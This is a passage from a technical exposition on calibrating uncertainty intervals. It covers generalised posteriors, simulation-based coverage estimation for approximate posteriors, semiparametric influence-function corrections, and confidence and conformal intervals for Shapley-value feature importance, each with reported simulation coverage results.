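| From the estimated variance | 96.0% | 57.2% |
| From the bootstrap | 95.5% | 56.4% |

Tuning the weight fixed the intervals in eight settings but not in the ninth, where the data contain few comparisons between similar people. The weight controls the spread of the posterior but, with a weak prior, barely affects its centre. The bootstrap can't detect a misplaced centre, because it measures variation around the original estimate rather than the distance from that estimate to the truth.

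On the benchmark of children that Balci and colleagues used, the tuned intervals for the average effect had 73% coverage in a set of 100 datasets and 69% in a set of 1,000. In the larger set, the intervals extended about 0.65 on either side of the centre, while the typical error was 1.3. A different loss, which weights outcomes by the probability of treatment and uses no predicted outcomes, gave 99% coverage, but its intervals were five times as wide.

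Coverage also depends on the quality of the predictions. In one simulated setting, coverage was 93% when linear regression supplied the predicted outcomes and treatment probabilities, and 28% when a small neural network did. Both versions had the same $\omega$ and therefore the same interval width, so the intervals did not show that the network's predictions were worse.

These results concern an average over the population. For the effect at particular feature values, which is closer to a local attribution, average coverage ranged from 54% to 100% across the nine settings. Javurek and colleagues caution that these results depend heavily on a modelling choice they did not optimise.

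The generalised posterior still combines a prior with data, and a good prior can reduce the error of the estimate. But its spread comes from an estimate of variation between datasets rather than a likelihood. With a weak prior, the interval is nearly the same as an ordinary confidence interval. Not relying on a likelihood can be an advantage if the likelihood is wrong. In a test with a misspecified outcome model but a correct model of who received treatment, standard Bayesian intervals had 0.6% coverage and generalised ones had 96.8%.

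A less radical option is to keep the model and correct only its posterior variance. *Calibrated Bayes analysis of cluster-randomized trials* (2025) does this for trials that assign whole groups to a treatment, because the posterior of a misspecified model leaves out some of the variation between samples.

### Estimating the coverage of an approximate posterior

If the model is adequate but the posterior is approximate, simulation can measure the damage. Lee, Nicholls and Ryder (2018), in *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets*, estimate how much probability the exact posterior gives to an approximate interval, without computing the exact posterior:

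1. Draw an effect from the prior and simulate a dataset from the model.
2. Compute the approximate interval for that dataset and record whether it contains the effect.
3. Repeat many times, then fit a logistic regression that predicts success from a few summaries of each dataset.
4. Use the regression to predict the probability of success for the real dataset.

The first two steps resemble simulation-based calibration, which averages over all the simulated datasets. Lee and colleagues instead estimate coverage for the observed dataset, so an analyst who reports the prior as the posterior no longer passes the check. If the data in the normal-prior example give an estimate of 4, the exact posterior has mean 2 and places only 48% of its probability in the prior's interval, −1.96 to 1.96.

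In the rain gauge example, the method would show that the 95% intervals from variational inference contain about 22% of the exact posterior probability. They would have to be seven times as wide to contain 95%. The analyst would need to widen them directly, because the correct ends lie about 14 standard deviations from the centre of the approximate posterior, and no realistic number of draws would include values that far out.

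This approach retains the Bayesian interpretation better than the others, since it aims at the interval the exact posterior would have given. It also relies entirely on the prior and the model. Lee and colleagues state that they measure the distortion from the approximation, not coverage of the true parameter, so their method would not detect a wrong noise level.

This takes a lot of computation because the analyst has to repeat the approximate inference for every simulated dataset. With high-dimensional data, few simulated datasets resemble the real one, so the regression has to extrapolate. Lee and colleagues also offer a version that draws effects from the approximate posterior, keeps only simulated datasets close to the real one and reweights them. Both versions failed on the largest problems the team tried.

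### Correcting one summary at a time

Flexible models often misplace the posterior for a single summary because the prior smooths the function as a whole. Yiu, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Semiparametric posterior corrections*, shift the posterior back without changing the model. For each posterior draw $P$ of the data distribution, they compute the summary $\chi(P)$ and add a correction based on the observations $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

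$$\tilde\chi = \chi(P) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\, \psi_P(z_i)$$

The influence function $\psi_P(z)$ measures how fast the summary changes when a little probability moves to the value $z$. The weights $W_i$ are random, sum to 1 and have mean $1/n$. The corrections tend to cancel if the draw agrees with the data. Otherwise, they move the summary towards the value the data support.

For example, let the summary be the integral of a squared probability density, $\int f^2$. If $f_0$ is the true density, the error of an uncorrected draw is

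$$\int f^2 - \int f_0^2 = 2\int f\,(f - f_0) - \int (f - f_0)^2$$

The influence function is $2f(z) - 2\int f^2$, and its average over the true distribution is $-2\int f\,(f - f_0)$. Adding this average cancels the first term and leaves only the squared term, so halving the error in the density now divides the remaining error by four.

The random weights keep the interval from becoming too narrow. If the summary is the average of a known function $g$, the posterior draw cancels and leaves $\sum_i W_i\, g(z_i)$. The spread of this sum matches the sampling variation, whereas with equal weights every draw would give the sample average and the interval would have no width. This version would have removed the bias in Rosa's histogram example, where the prior shifted the estimated mean.

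Yiu and colleagues tested the squared-density summary on 1,000 simulated datasets at each of two sample sizes:

| Observations | Posterior | Coverage | Bias | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Original | 64.9% | −0.0098 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | Corrected | 93.7% | −0.0040 | 0.043 |
| 2,000 | Original | 67.4% | −0.0068 | 0.021 |
| 2,000 | Corrected | 95.8% | −0.0025 | 0.032 |

The correction removed about 60% of the bias and made the intervals 1.5 times as wide. It was also applied to Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a sum of many small decision trees, on the 7,700 datasets of a 2016 competition in estimating average treatment effects. The corrected posterior reached 95% coverage across all the datasets, which none of the 24 submissions had done.

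A correction can widen intervals much less than this. *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026) used influence functions to correct bands for a curve showing how the average outcome would change if people's chances of treatment changed by different amounts. Uncorrected BART bands contained the entire curve in 87% of datasets with 500 observations but 75% of those with 5,000. The correction raised coverage in the larger samples to 95% and widened the bands by 5%. For a smoother version of BART, it raised coverage from 87% to 95% and made the bands slightly narrower.

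The method relies on a large-sample theorem instead of ground truth. The posterior must approach the true distribution fast enough that the squared error becomes negligible compared with the width of the interval. In the density example, the error must shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$. *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections* (2026) makes a similar assumption to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

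The summary must also have an influence function. The average slope of a smooth function usually has one, but the slope at a single input of a flexible function does not. A mean squared slope has one too, but when the feature has no effect, that influence function is zero everywhere and corrects nothing.

The corrected draws no longer come from a posterior under the stated prior. The analyst can still use the original posterior for other purposes, and can use the same draws to correct several summaries. But as the cancellation for averages shows, the correction can remove everything the prior contributed, including information the analyst wanted to use.

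### Intervals designed for coverage

Another option is to construct intervals without a posterior, designing them from the start to achieve the desired coverage. Gnasso does this for the global version of conditional Shapley values described earlier, using the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The interval accounts for uncertainty about the distribution of the features, but the function was fixed in the simulations.

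Squared errors cause a bias here too. The method estimates the expected prediction given some of the features by averaging over 20 random draws of the others, then squares its distance from the actual prediction. Sampling error in the average makes the squared distance too large. Gnasso therefore splits the draws into two independent halves with averages $\hat v_a$ and $\hat v_b$ and uses

$$\big(f(x) - \hat v_a\big)\big(f(x) - \hat v_b\big)$$

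The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. In the main simulation, the most important feature has a true importance of 4 and an interval about 1.1 wide. Without the split, its estimates would average 4.2, and coverage would fall to about 89%.

With the default settings (500 observations and five independent features), coverage across 50 datasets ranged from 90% to 100%, depending on the feature. In a run of 100 datasets, it ranged from 91% to 96%. Both results are compatible with 95%.

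More data make the undercoverage worse for strongly correlated features. At a correlation of 0.9, coverage for one of the two features fell from 76% with 500 observations to 46% with 2,000. With 2,000 observations, the actual variation between datasets was three times the estimated standard error. Gnasso recommends reporting one combined importance for such features. A wrong assumption about how features depend on each other also lowered coverage, to 80% and 88% for the two features involved.

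Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, target the data-generating function instead. They construct confidence sets for local Shapley values that show how each feature changes the expected effect of a treatment. These values are too irregular to estimate precisely at every input, so they smooth them by combining values from similar people. If the smoothing is chosen suitably, the smoothed values are zero for everyone only if the original values are. This allows a valid large-sample test of whether a feature matters to anyone. The values can be positive or negative, so zero is not at the edge of their range. The test assumes that everyone has a reasonable chance of receiving each treatment and that the models of outcomes and treatment are accurate enough.

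A narrow confidence set around the smoothed Shapley values doesn't imply an equally narrow interval for one person's value. Smoothing averages the values, which almost removes any rapid variation between similar people.

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (Chandy, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) uses a target that doesn't require the true function. The method divides the inputs into types, such as brain scans and protein measurements, and scores each type by how much it reduces the prediction error for one person. It trains a separate model on every combination of types, so ten types require about a thousand models. It then computes Shapley values for people whose data were not used to train the models, and estimates how the upper and lower ends of the distribution of these values depend on the inputs. The ends estimated from a new person's inputs form that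 person's interval.

The main assumption is that the new person comes from the same population as the others. The method doesn't need a prior or a correct model, and the interval has no Bayesian interpretation. The guaranteed coverage is slightly below the nominal level, because the penalty that keeps the learned endpoints smooth can lower coverage.

The interval's target is the score computed for one person, which includes the noise in that person's outcome, so more data do not make the interval arbitrarily narrow. Suppose the agronomist scores fertiliser by how much including it in the model reduces the squared error of the prediction for a single plot. If the true effect is 1.2 tonnes and the model has learned it exactly, the scores average 1.44, but 95% of them fall between −3.3 and 6.1. A negative score means only that, because of noise, including fertiliser made the prediction for that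 plot worse.

Once the outcome is known, anyone can compute the score and check whether the interval contained it, so coverage can be measured on real data. Chandy and colleagues report how well the selected types of data predict outcomes, but not how often the intervals contain the scores. High coverage would not be evidence of effects in the world, because the same guarantee would apply if the outcomes were shuffled.
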